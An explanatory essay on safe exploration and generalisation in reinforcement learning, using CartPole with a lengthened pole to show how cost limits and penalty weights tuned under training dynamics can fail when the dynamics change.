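# Safe exploration and generalisation in reinforcement learning: why cautious training may not transfer when the dynamics change

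## Cautious learning and changed conditions: the two problems and their vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. A run is called an episode, and the total reward over an episode is called the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

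The environment's dynamics are the way the next state depends on the current state and action. The agent usually isn't told the dynamics, so it has to learn what its actions lead to by taking them. Exploration means taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows, in order to learn from the results. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the simplest method, the agent takes its top-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise. States, actions, rewards and dynamics together make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

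A random action in an Atari game loses some points at worst, but a robot helicopter that tries random actions may hit the ground. Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while avoiding harmful states, or at least keeping them rare. An agent that gets through training without an accident can still have one later if conditions change, for example if the helicopter carries a heavier load or the wind is stronger. The dynamics under which the agent learned are the training dynamics (some papers write "nominal"), and a difference between those and the dynamics at deployment is a dynamics shift. Researchers have mostly studied safe exploration and dynamics shift separately, but the question of whether caution learned in training survives a shift involves both.

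### CartPole

CartPole, a small standard task, makes the question concrete. It goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson's *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983). The agent pushes a cart along a frictionless track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The current rules are in *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. At each step the agent must push left or right with a fixed force. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, which all start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Each step earns one point, so a perfect score is 500, and Gymnasium's threshold for a good policy is 475. A step lasts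 0.02 seconds in OCaml's *package fehu*, a reimplementation whose constants match Gymnasium's, so a perfect episode lasts ten seconds.

The physics fits in a few lines. Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole* gives a formula for the pole's angular acceleration that simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{6}{\ell} \cdot \frac{g\sin\theta - \tau\cos\theta}{4 - 3\mu\cos^2\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $g$ is gravity, $\ell$ is the length of the pole, $\mu$ is the pole's share of the combined mass of pole and cart, and $\tau$ combines the push on the cart with a term for the swing of the pole. The length $\ell$ sits in the denominator, and it enters $\tau$ as well. It appears nowhere in the list of actions and nowhere in the reward. Swap the standard pole, which is one unit long, for a pole of two units, and the task is word for word the same; only the way the state responds to a push has changed.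 That is a dynamics shift in about as pure a form as one can get.

The four numbers the agent observes also don't include the pole's length. A policy that uses only those numbers will therefore give the same push for the same four numbers, even if the long pole needs a different push from the short one.

CartPole also helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The starting state is random, so an agent that has seen a million starts still cannot predict the next one. This chance in the environment itself is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Nothing after the start is random in the standard task, but an agent that has only ever balanced the short pole has no good basis for predicting what a pole of twice the length will do. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and some practice with the longer pole would remove it. Another million episodes with the short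 pole would do little to reduce it. A neural network will also produce an action for the long pole just as readily as for the short one, and nothing in the output will indicate that the action is a guess.

### Costs, limits and penalties

CartPole's reward has no separate entry for danger. Suppose a designer worries about the ends of the track and would like the cart to stay within 2 units of the centre. She can define a cost, a second signal beside the reward, that is 1 on every step the cart spends outside that band and 0 on every other step. She then picks a cost limit, the most of it she will accept. Maximising reward while the expected cost stays under the limit is a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Altman set out in 1999:

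$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ is its expected total reward, $J_c$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the limit. Most versions discount both totals, so rewards and costs count for slightly less with each step into the future.

A cruder way to make an agent cautious is to fold the cost $c$ into the reward $r$, so that the agent maximises $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a step outside the designer's band still earns half a point, so the agent loses little by staying there. With $\lambda = 3$, the same step earns minus two. Dropping the pole earns zero from then on, so an agent that has drifted out of the band and cannot get back quickly would do better to let it fall.

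The two forms are closely related. The usual way to solve the constrained problem, as laid out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to turn it into

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

which is the penalty form again with a weight that moves. While the policy's cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and the minimisation drives $\lambda$ up; when the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ sinks back towards zero. A penalty weight that training adjusts in this way is a Lagrange multiplier.

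The limit in this definition applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls the constrained Markov decision process the standard theoretical framework for safety constraints, but warns that its guarantees are only statistical. With a limit of 25, a policy that incurs no cost in three episodes out of four and a cost of 100 in the fourth still satisfies the constraint. The average is also taken under particular dynamics. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), the expectations for reward and for cost both carry the subscripts $\pi$ and $\mathcal{P}$, the policy and the transition probabilities. Calling a policy safe therefore means that it is safe under $\mathcal{P}$, which for CartPole depends on the length of the pole.

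### Two problems on one list

The habit of treating safe exploration and distributional shift as separate topics owes a lot to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift among five practical problems behind accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. To explore safely, the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift covers any difference between training and deployment conditions, including changed dynamics. The robot may carry habits from one workplace into another where they do harm, such as using harsh factory-floor cleaners in an office, or it may meet an office pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap.

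The paper attributes both problems to the same kind of failure. The designer has specified the right objective, but something bad happens because the system makes decisions from too little data, badly chosen data, or a model that cannot express what it needs to. For exploration, Amodei and colleagues reviewed objectives that penalise rare disasters, human demonstrations, practice in simulators, and rules that confine the agent to regions from which it can recover. For shift, they drew mostly on statistical methods for reweighting training examples, training on several distributions at once, and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly.

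The two discussions nearly overlap on the use of simulators. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn about danger in a simulator and then explore more conservatively in the real world. They acknowledged that no simulator matches the world exactly. An agent that follows this plan for safe exploration therefore learns what is dangerous under one set of dynamics and applies the lesson under another.

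*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents software tests for eight safety problems, including safe exploration and distributional shift, which have separate maps. A gridworld is a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The boards in these tests are at most ten by ten. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

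Leike and colleagues test safe exploration on an island. The agent is a robot that has to walk to a goal, and stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. Besides its view of the board, the agent receives its distance to the nearest water cell, which must stay above zero throughout, including during learning. The test for distributional shift uses a lake of lava with a bridge over it. The agent trains on one layout and is tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues used a single training layout because an agent that had practised on many variants would hardly have to generalise.

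Rainbow and A2C, two then-recent deep reinforcement learning algorithms, trained for a million steps on each map. On the island, both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Both ignored the distance signal because neither had a mechanism for using it. In the shifted lava world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. An agent that reaches the goal within 50 steps scores zero or better, and one that spends the entire episode pushing against a wall scores −100. Some agents did push against a wall for the whole episode, and others headed straight for the lava. These averages exclude the worst quarter of the training runs, so they probably overstate how well the algorithms performed.

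Neither agent in the lava test was cautious, so the result is not evidence about caution. Testing the two problems together would mean training an agent to respect the distance signal on the island and then moving the shoreline, and the suite contains no such test. Leike and colleagues did suggest that caution could help, at least with the lava. They attributed the brittleness of ordinary policies to insensitivity to risk, and they named two kinds of policy that could cope with a moved bridge. One detects where the lava is and steers around it. The other takes the safest path it can find in training, such as the one furthest from the lava, which leaves enough margin that a shift of one cell does no harm.

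That reasoning is sound for lava, but it may not carry over to poles. In the lava world, distance from a hazard is a margin that can be measured on the map, and the agent's observation includes the displaced bridge. A longer pole changes the effect of each push, but the limits stay at 12 degrees and 2.4 units, and the agent's four numbers look normal at the start. Whether keeping well clear of the limits on a short pole provides any margin on a long one depends on the dynamics and isn't obvious.

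The two problems are still treated separately. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the gridworlds with language models as the agents, and lists the island and the shifted layout as separate tests.

### Constrained learning becomes the standard form

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, and released a test bed for it called Safety Gym. They wanted to specify safety requirements separately from the task, and thought limits expressed those requirements more naturally than trade-offs did. A safety requirement typically has a point, marked by a cost limit, at which it is met and beyond which going further makes the system no safer in any useful sense.

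They mainly criticised the fixed penalty. A designer cannot work out beforehand which penalty weight will produce the level of safety she wants. If the weight is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. Even a weight that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not account for accidents during training. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the first difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under the constrained approach, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

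It is less clear how much this helps with the second difficulty. Ray and colleagues conceded that the constrained Markov decision process defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to stay within them while learning. They added that standard algorithms, which neither model the environment nor store past experience, must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. To track this, they recommended reporting the average cost over all of training alongside the cost of the finished policy. Many later benchmark studies have reported only the finished policy's return and cost, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

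A standing objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody has to write the cost function and may get it wrong, so constraints only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour to a new place. Ray and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They answered that agents can learn costs from human feedback, just as they learn rewards, and conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. That seems right, but it concerns the cost function and not the policy. If the robot has a heavier arm, the rule may hold just as well while the movements that used to satisfy it no longer do.

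The paper left two transfer problems for later work: adapting to new safety requirements on the same task, and adapting to a new task under the same requirements. Neither involves a change in dynamics. Later work still adopted the proposal. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the second half of a doctoral thesis on it, and the 2025 survey and both 2026 papers cited above on costs and limits also use the constrained Markov decision process. The standard formal account of safe exploration therefore developed without covering changes in dynamics.

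### Two claims, and three places to put caution

People who worry about cautious agents under changed dynamics may have either of two claims in mind, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

Policies trained to be safe often become unsafe when the dynamics change, and researchers have documented this well. They take a policy that meets its safety constraint in training, change the dynamics and count the violations.

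The stronger claim is that caution during training makes the failure worse, so a less cautious agent would have coped better. Far fewer experiments test this, because it requires comparing a cautious agent with an otherwise identical incautious one under the same shift. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* notes that a focus on safety can conflict with the need to explore, and an agent that has explored less may plausibly know less about the situations it faces after a shift. But the argument from margins, which Leike and colleagues made for the lava, suggests the opposite. Neither argument is strong enough to settle the question without experiments.

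"Worse" can mean a larger safety generalisation gap or less safety under the new dynamics. The gap is the difference between how safe a policy is under the training dynamics and how safe it is under unseen ones. In an invented example, a cautious policy has no violations per hundred episodes on the short pole and 30 on a long one, while an ordinary policy has 40 and 60. The cautious policy has the larger gap, 30 against 20, but it is still the one to deploy because it has fewer violations on both poles. A wider gap alone does not show that caution did harm, which would require the cautious policy to be less safe than the ordinary one under the new dynamics.

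"Caution" itself is too coarse a word for the stronger claim, since a designer can put it in different places.

A designer can build caution into the experience the agent gathers. In CartPole, for example, a supervisor might catch the pole when it leans six degrees during training and reset it. The agent then never encounters a larger lean, which narrows its coverage, the set of states and actions it has experienced.

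A designer can build caution into the objective through a penalty weight, a cost limit, or a risk-averse criterion such as conditional value at risk, which scores a policy by its average outcome in the worst fraction of cases. The agent may still visit any state, but training scores what happens there in a way that encourages caution.

Or she can leave training unchanged and add caution when the policy chooses actions at deployment, usually with a shield, a filter that checks each action the policy picks and replaces or discourages it if it looks unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a filter to intervene: it can hide unsafe actions from the policy before it chooses, swap an unsafe choice for a safe one, or move it to the nearest safe action. All three need some model of what each action will lead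 to, so a shield that computes its predictions for a short pole can be wrong about a long one.

In practice the places overlap. An agent normally collects its data with the same policy it is improving, so a penalty for nearing the end of the track soon keeps it away from there, and a change to the objective also changes its experience. Engineers can also run a shield during training, where it restricts experience much as the supervisor with the pole does. Simulation can separate the objective from the experience because a simulated cart can crash harmlessly, so an agent could see every kind of failure and still learn to avoid them all. If caution harms transfer by limiting experience, the harm should appear in an agent trained under the supervisor but not in this one.

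## What a longer pole changes in CartPole

A long pole falls more slowly than a short one, but the cart needs more room to stop it from falling. Both facts follow from the equations of the task, and the need for more room means that a sensible precaution can cause a fall. The calculation below, which is original, compares the standard pole with one five times as long.

### What the code means by length

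Gymnasium's source code sets the pole's `length` to 0.5, with a comment explaining that this is half the pole's length. Google (2020) kept both the value and the comment in a port of the code. The standard pole is therefore one metre long, and a `length` of 2.5 in an experiment that uses this code means a five-metre pole. The formula quoted earlier used the full length $\ell$; from here on, $l$ is the half-length, as in the code.

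The code sets the pole's mass to 0.1 kilograms and the cart's to 1 kilogram, whatever the pole's length, so the five-metre pole weighs the same as the one-metre pole. The push also stays at 10 newtons. The code multiplies the pole's mass by its half-length once, when it creates the environment, and stores the product. Someone who changes the length afterwards must update the product too, or the simulation will use the old length in some calculations and the new length in others.

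### The point the cart has to pass

For small angles, the equation for the pole simplifies to

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,\theta'' = g\theta - x''$$

where $\theta$ is the lean in radians, $x$ is the cart's position and a double prime marks an acceleration. Gravity increases the lean, and accelerating the cart in the direction of the lean reduces it. The approximation is good here, because the episode ends at 12 degrees (0.21 radians), where the sine of the angle differs from the angle by less than one per cent.

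One more simplification is to ignore the pole's pull on the cart. A push of 10 newtons on a total of 1.1 kilograms then accelerates the cart at about 9.1 metres per second squared, whatever the pole is doing. The full equations give about seven per cent more for an upright pole of any length, so the simplification makes little difference.

Now define

$$y = x + \tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,\theta, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{3g}{4l}$$

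Here $y$ is the horizontal position of a point two thirds of the way up the pole, and $\omega$ measures how fast the pole falls. Differentiating $y$ twice and substituting the first equation gives $y'' = g\theta = \omega^2(y - x)$. The last step is to allow for the speed at which that point is already moving:

$$z = y + \frac{y'}{\omega}, \qquad z' = y' + \omega(y - x) = \omega(z - x)$$

Suppose the pole leans to the right. While the cart is to the left of $z$, the right-hand side is positive and $z$ moves further right, faster as the gap widens. If the cart gets to the right of $z$, the sign flips and $z$ starts to move back left. So the cart can save the pole only by passing $z$.

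If the cart starts at rest in the centre with the pole motionless at a lean of $\theta_0$, then $z$ starts at $\frac{4}{3}l\theta_0$. It keeps moving away from the centre until the cart passes it, so the cart must travel more than $\frac{4}{3}l\theta_0$. For a lean of 0.2 radians, that is about 0.13 metres with the standard pole ($l = 0.5$) and 0.67 metres with the long one ($l = 2.5$). The longer pole also lowers $\omega$ from 3.8 to 1.7 per second.

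These distances are lower bounds, which a cart could approach only with an unlimited push. The real cart needs time to speed up and slow down, and $z$ keeps moving during that time. Solving the equation for $z$ shows that the pole is recoverable only if the cart can follow some path $x(t)$ for which

$$\omega\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega t}\,x(t)\,dt \;\ge\; z(0)$$

If the cart may travel no further than $b$, its best plan is to push at full strength for half the distance, brake at full strength for the other half, and stop at $b$. With $a$ for the cart's acceleration, the largest lean it can correct from rest is

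$$\theta_{\max} = \frac{a}{g}\left(1 - e^{-\omega\sqrt{b/a}}\right)^2$$

The pole's length enters this formula only through $\omega\sqrt{b/a}$, which depends on the ratio of $b$ to $l$. A pole five times as long therefore needs exactly five times the room. On an endless track, the bracketed term would approach one and the formula would no longer depend on the length.

| | Standard pole ($l$ = 0.5 m) | Long pole ($l$ = 2.5 m) |
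|---|---|---|
| Falling rate $\omega$ | 3.8 per second | 1.7 per second |
| Time for a small lean to double with the cart still | 0.34 s | 0.77 s |
| Change in the pole's angular velocity from one push | 0.27 rad/s | 0.055 rad/s |
| Travel needed at a lean of 0.2 rad, unlimited push | 0.13 m | 0.67 m |
| Travel needed at a lean of 0.2 rad, standard push | 0.24 m | 1.2 m |

The second row shows that a longer pole gives the agent more time to react. The agent acts every 0.02 seconds, so it has about 38 actions before a small lean doubles, compared with 17 for the standard pole. But the third row shows that each push changes the long pole's angular velocity only a fifth as much. Cancelling the same angular velocity therefore takes five times as many pushes, and the cart travels further while it makes them. If a policy has learned how many pushes it takes to stop a fall, that number is right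 only for the pole it trained on.

Researchers don't agree on whether a long pole is harder to balance. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a very light, long pole would be harder. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, a paper on training against worst-case disturbances, class long poles as easier and short ones as harder. The equations above partly support both views, because a long pole is easier for an agent with slow reactions and plenty of track, and harder for one with little track.

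### A precaution that causes the fall

A cautious designer might restrict the cart's room to move. Suppose she is worried about the ends of the track and penalises the agent heavily for every step the cart spends more than 0.5 metres from the centre. This limit is stricter than the two-unit band in the earlier example, but with the standard pole the agent can still learn to score 500 points without any penalty. A cart at the centre can recover a motionless pole tilted at the full 12 degrees by travelling about 0.26 metres. The limit will therefore appear harmless in every check under the training dynamics.

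With the long pole, the track still ends 2.4 metres from the centre, and a cart that used 1.3 metres of it could save the pole from a 12-degree lean. A cart that stops at 0.5 metres can save it only from leans below 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees), even with an unlimited push, because beyond that $z$ starts outside the band and the cart never reaches it. With the standard push, the threshold drops to about 0.10 radians (6 degrees). For the standard pole, the same formula gives 0.33 radians, well past the lean at which the episode ends.

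When the longer pole leans by 0.2 radians, the right response is to drive the cart 1.2 metres towards the lean. The cautious agent brakes after half a metre, as it learned to do, and the pole falls because the agent kept to that limit. The ends of the track haven't moved, and the designer's worry about them is still reasonable. But a recovery now takes more room, and the half-metre limit was safe only because recoveries used to be short.

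The agent may rarely meet such a lean, which weakens the example. In the worst starting state that Gymnasium allows, with all four observed numbers at 0.05, $z$ starts at about 0.34 metres for the long pole, and a perfect controller could just save the pole without leaving the half-metre band. The fall therefore requires either an outside bump or a policy that lets the lean grow too large to correct within the band. The second seems quite likely for a policy whose pushes suit a pole that responds five times as strongly, but the algebra does not prove it. The algebra also does not prove that a neural network will stay within 0.5 metres under conditions it has never seen. A penalty discourages crossing the line in training, but experiments are needed to find out what the network does near the line with an unfamiliar pole.

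The result also depends on which quantity the designer chose to limit. If she had penalised large leans instead of large excursions, the agent would have learned to correct leans early, and $z$ would have stayed closer to the cart. That habit would probably transfer much better to the long pole. Learning to keep clear of a limit on the short pole can therefore leave the agent with enough margin on the long one or too little, depending on whether the new dynamics require more of what it learned to use sparingly.

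### How ordinary agents cope

The algebra gives limits on what any controller can do, but it doesn't show how trained agents behave. The natural baseline is an ordinary agent, trained without a safety penalty. If ordinary agents failed whenever the pole was lengthened, caution would explain little of the failure in cautious agents.

In a large early test, Packer and colleagues built three versions of CartPole and of five other control tasks. The first version keeps the dynamics fixed at the default values. The second varies the push from 5 to 15, the pole's length from 0.25 to 0.75, and its mass from 0.05 to 0.5 between episodes. The third draws from more extreme values outside those ranges. They trained agents on each version for 15,000 episodes, tested them on all three for 1,000 episodes, and repeated the procedure five times. An episode lasted at most 200 steps, and a run counted as a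 success if the pole stayed up for at least 195.

Their extrapolation score combines three cases in which the test dynamics differ from the training dynamics: fixed to varied, fixed to extreme, and varied to extreme. It is the geometric mean of the three success rates, so one very bad case lowers it sharply. On CartPole, A2C, which did so badly in the shifted lava world, scored 93.6 per cent with a simple feed-forward network. PPO, another widely used algorithm, scored 86.2 per cent. Both succeeded every time when trained and tested on the fixed, default dynamics, or trained and tested on the varied ones.

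That decline is milder than the experimenters intended. They had picked the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on fixed dynamics would struggle in the varied version and fail in the extreme one. Results on other tasks were closer to this. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO succeeded in 85.5 per cent of episodes on the default dynamics but had an extrapolation score of 10.4. On MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, A2C and PPO with simple networks scored better on extrapolation than on familiar variation. Packer and colleagues attributed this to easy cases among the extreme ones, such as a light car with a strong engine. Unfamiliar dynamics can therefore be easier than familiar ones, and a success rate averaged over many settings does not show which settings cause failures.

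The CartPole result has a more basic limitation as evidence about longer poles. Packer and colleagues varied push, length and mass together and gave no separate figures for length. In the varied version, the pole was also at most 50% longer than the standard one, which by the calculation above requires only 50% more room.

They also tested EPOpt, a risk-averse method. In their runs it learned from all of the first 10,000 episodes, then only from the worst tenth. Combined with PPO and a feed-forward network, it raised the average extrapolation score over the six tasks from 48.4 to 59.3 per cent, but on CartPole it lowered the score from 86.2 to 73.6. This is one of the few comparisons of a cautious objective with its ordinary counterpart under the same shift. However, the standard deviation over the five runs was more than 12 points for both methods, so the CartPole difference could easily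 be chance.

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) test the effect of length more cleanly in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. Their version of the task runs in a different physics simulator, and the agent chooses both how hard and in which direction to push. They trained an ordinary agent on a 0.5-metre pole for 30,000 episodes and tested it on poles of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres (an appendix lists 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3). Poles about four times as long need roughly four times the room and fall about half as fast.

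For comparison, they trained a robust agent, which also acted only with the short pole. At each learning update, it calculated what the next state would have been with pole lengths of 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and learned from the worst outcome. This gave it information about poles very close to the test lengths, which the ordinary agent never had. Averaged over five runs, the robust agent did clearly better than the ordinary agent on the long poles. The results are in bar charts without printed values, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

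In one of two follow-up experiments on why the ordinary agent fell behind, Mankowitz and colleagues gave it three times as many training episodes. It did no better on the long poles and sometimes did worse, which they attributed to overfitting to the training pole. This fits the earlier point about epistemic uncertainty.

In the other, they trained the agents on the middle or the longest of the three pole lengths instead of the shortest. The ordinary agent then performed about as well as the robust one on the long test poles. This is good evidence that long poles are not especially hard to balance. The ordinary agent could balance them once it had trained on a similar length, so its earlier failure came from the difference in length between the training pole and the test poles.

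The robust agent performed worse on the test poles when the longest pole it considered in training was 3.5 metres, well beyond the test lengths. It still performed better than the ordinary agent.

The most recent and most direct test across a range of pole lengths comes from Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. They trained agents on standard CartPole for 500 episodes, then tested them with poles 25 to 200 per cent of the normal length. Each result averages 20 test episodes and three training runs. The best of three ordinary agents scored about 330 to 480 out of 500, depending on the length. A robust agent, trained to do well under the worst dynamics within a set distance of the training dynamics, scored near 500 at every length tested.

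Doubling the pole's length hurts an ordinary agent's performance but does not ruin it. Some of the shortfall may not come from the longer pole, since even at the normal length, which the sweep includes, the best ordinary agent scored no more than about 480. Ghosh and colleagues also reported the best of several settings of one tuning parameter for their own method, and the chosen setting differed between types of disturbance. This probably favours their method in the comparison. Three training runs is also a small sample.

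The same experiments also tested a weaker push. With the push cut by 40 to 80 per cent, the robust agent's scores fell to between roughly 150 and 400, and DQN, one of the ordinary agents, stayed below about 260. The formula for $\theta_{\max}$ suggests why. A weaker push lowers $a/g$, which reduces the largest lean the agent can correct, however long the track is. A longer pole leaves that maximum unchanged and only increases the room needed, and an agent with 2.4 metres on either side has more than enough. The half-metre limit matters so much in the worked example because it restricts the extra room that a longer pole needs.

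Some ordinary training methods cope with far longer poles. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an agent trained on lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and pushes from 7 to 13 scored above 195 at lengths of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8. Its training included a penalty on how much information its network retained about each observation. A policy trained on short poles therefore does not always fail on long ones. But the pushes in those tests were 80 and 160, many times stronger than in training. A push's effect on the pole's rotation depends on the push divided by the length, and in three of the six combinations that ratio was inside the training range or just below it. A long pole pushed this hard may respond much like the short poles used in training.

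All these scores depend on how long the pole stays up, and they don't measure how much of the track the cart used. An ordinary agent could balance the five-metre pole for all 500 steps and get a perfect return, even if it spent an unacceptable number of those steps outside the designer's half-metre band. The cautious agent that dropped the pole would get a poor return despite never leaving the band.

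## Why a penalty secures safety only for the training dynamics

The half-metre limit on the cart's travel was a fixed rule that happened to suit a short pole. A designer who sets a cost limit and lets training adjust the penalty weight can still make that kind of mistake. Training adjusts the weight using only the cost the agent incurs under the training dynamics, and the adjustment stops when training ends.

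### How training sets the penalty weight

An algorithm of this kind alternates between adjusting the weight and improving the policy. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their cost, which gives an estimate $\hat{J}_c$. It then moves the penalty weight $\lambda$ according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $\alpha$ is a small step size. With the new weight, it improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, runs fresh episodes and starts again. If the limit is 25 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises the weight by 0.15, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned price for violating the constraint.

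Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this rule is what engineers call integral control. The correction depends on the error accumulated so far, and the cost limit is the setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat. Accumulated error takes time to grow and shrink, so the cost tends to overshoot the limit and then oscillate around it. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, both the cost and the weight oscillated throughout training. Stooke and colleagues damped the oscillations by adding terms for the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces them further with a controller that also estimates disturbances.

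These refinements make training safer. They also make the cost follow the limit more closely, so they don't leave a reserve below it.

Engineers deploy only the policy network, without the penalty weight. Unless they add a way to measure penalised behaviour after deployment, the policy receives no further correction.

### Why the policy ends up at the limit

A small invented example shows where the process settles. An agent chooses a speed $v$. Its reward is $v$ and its cost is $kv^2$, where $k$ represents the dynamics, such as how slippery the road is. The cost limit is 0.25. For a given penalty weight $\lambda$, the agent maximises $v - \lambda k v^2$, so its best speed is $1/(2\lambda k)$. In training, $k = 1$, the weight starts at 0.5, the step size is 1, and the agent finds its best speed after every change in the weight.

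| Round | Penalty weight | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first update makes the agent much safer than it needs to be. The cost is then below the limit, so every later update lowers the penalty weight and makes the agent less safe. The process stops when the cost is exactly 0.25.

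Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, proved a general version of this result. They call a problem tempting if some policy that breaks the cost limit earns more reward than the best policy within it. In a tempting problem, the best policy within the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

If the cost limit is 25, a policy with an expected cost of 20 can't be the best one permitted when another policy earns more reward at an expected cost of 120. An agent could follow the higher-reward policy in a randomly chosen 5% of episodes and the other policy in the rest. This would increase its expected reward and bring its expected cost to 25, which the limit allows.

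The theorem describes an exact optimum, which trained networks only approximate, though they seem to come close. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained two standard algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, in Safety Gym, OpenAI's test bed. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adjusted penalty weight. Instead of keeping a penalty weight, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) solves a small constrained problem at each update. With a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost of both fell to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither algorithm's cost fell all the way to zero.

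Ray and colleagues saw it as an advantage that constraints give the system no incentive to become safer once it is safe enough. That is a fair argument if the dynamics stay the same. If the dynamics might change, a cost below the limit is useful because it leaves room for the cost to rise.

### What a stricter limit can repair

Suppose now that $k$ is 1.2 at deployment. The agent still drives at 0.5, so its cost is 0.30, which is 20% over the limit. Any increase in $k$ would have put it over, because its cost in training was already at the limit. If $k$ had fallen instead, the agent would have stayed safe but driven more slowly than it could have.

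The penalty weight carries over to the new dynamics reasonably well, but the speed that the agent learned from it does not. If the agent retrained at $k = 1.2$ with the weight held at 1, it would slow down to about 0.42 and its cost would be 0.21, within the limit. He et al. found something similar on a larger scale. They searched for an additional cost function on one Safety Gym task, then used it to train agents with other tasks, robots and obstacles, and those agents also reached zero violations.

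Retraining isn't always possible, so a designer may prefer to build in a margin. She could train with a limit of 0.208 instead of 0.25. The agent would then settle at a speed of 0.456, and its cost at $k = 1.2$ would be 0.25. This reduces the speed by about 9%, and she has to guess how bad the road could get. If $k$ might double, she needs a training limit of 0.125, which reduces the speed by 29%. The update can also use the worst cost over a range of dynamics, as in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020).

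Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a general lower bound on the slack that a policy trained in a simulator has in the real environment, meaning how far its cost is below the real limit. The slack is at least the margin built into the simulator's limit minus the most that the difference between the two environments can add to the cost, apart from a small correction for cutting off long episodes. They also prove that, without a margin, a policy that uses up the simulated limit breaks the real one if the simulator is optimistic, meaning that the policy incurs more cost in reality than in simulation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) likewise warns that a policy can easily violate constraints in the real environment that it satisfied in the simulator.

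A stricter limit works in the speed example because driving more slowly is safer at every value of $k$. With the long pole, however, the change in dynamics affects which action is safe.

Suppose the CartPole designer assigns a cost to each step outside the half-metre band and a large cost to dropping the pole. Consider two policies that are identical except that one always stops the cart at half a metre, while the other keeps going if the pole would otherwise fall. With the standard pole, neither policy needs to leave the band, so both can have a cost of zero, and no cost limit can rule out one and allow the other. With a pole five times as long and a lean of 0.2 radians, the first policy drops the pole, while the second saves it by spending some steps outside the band.

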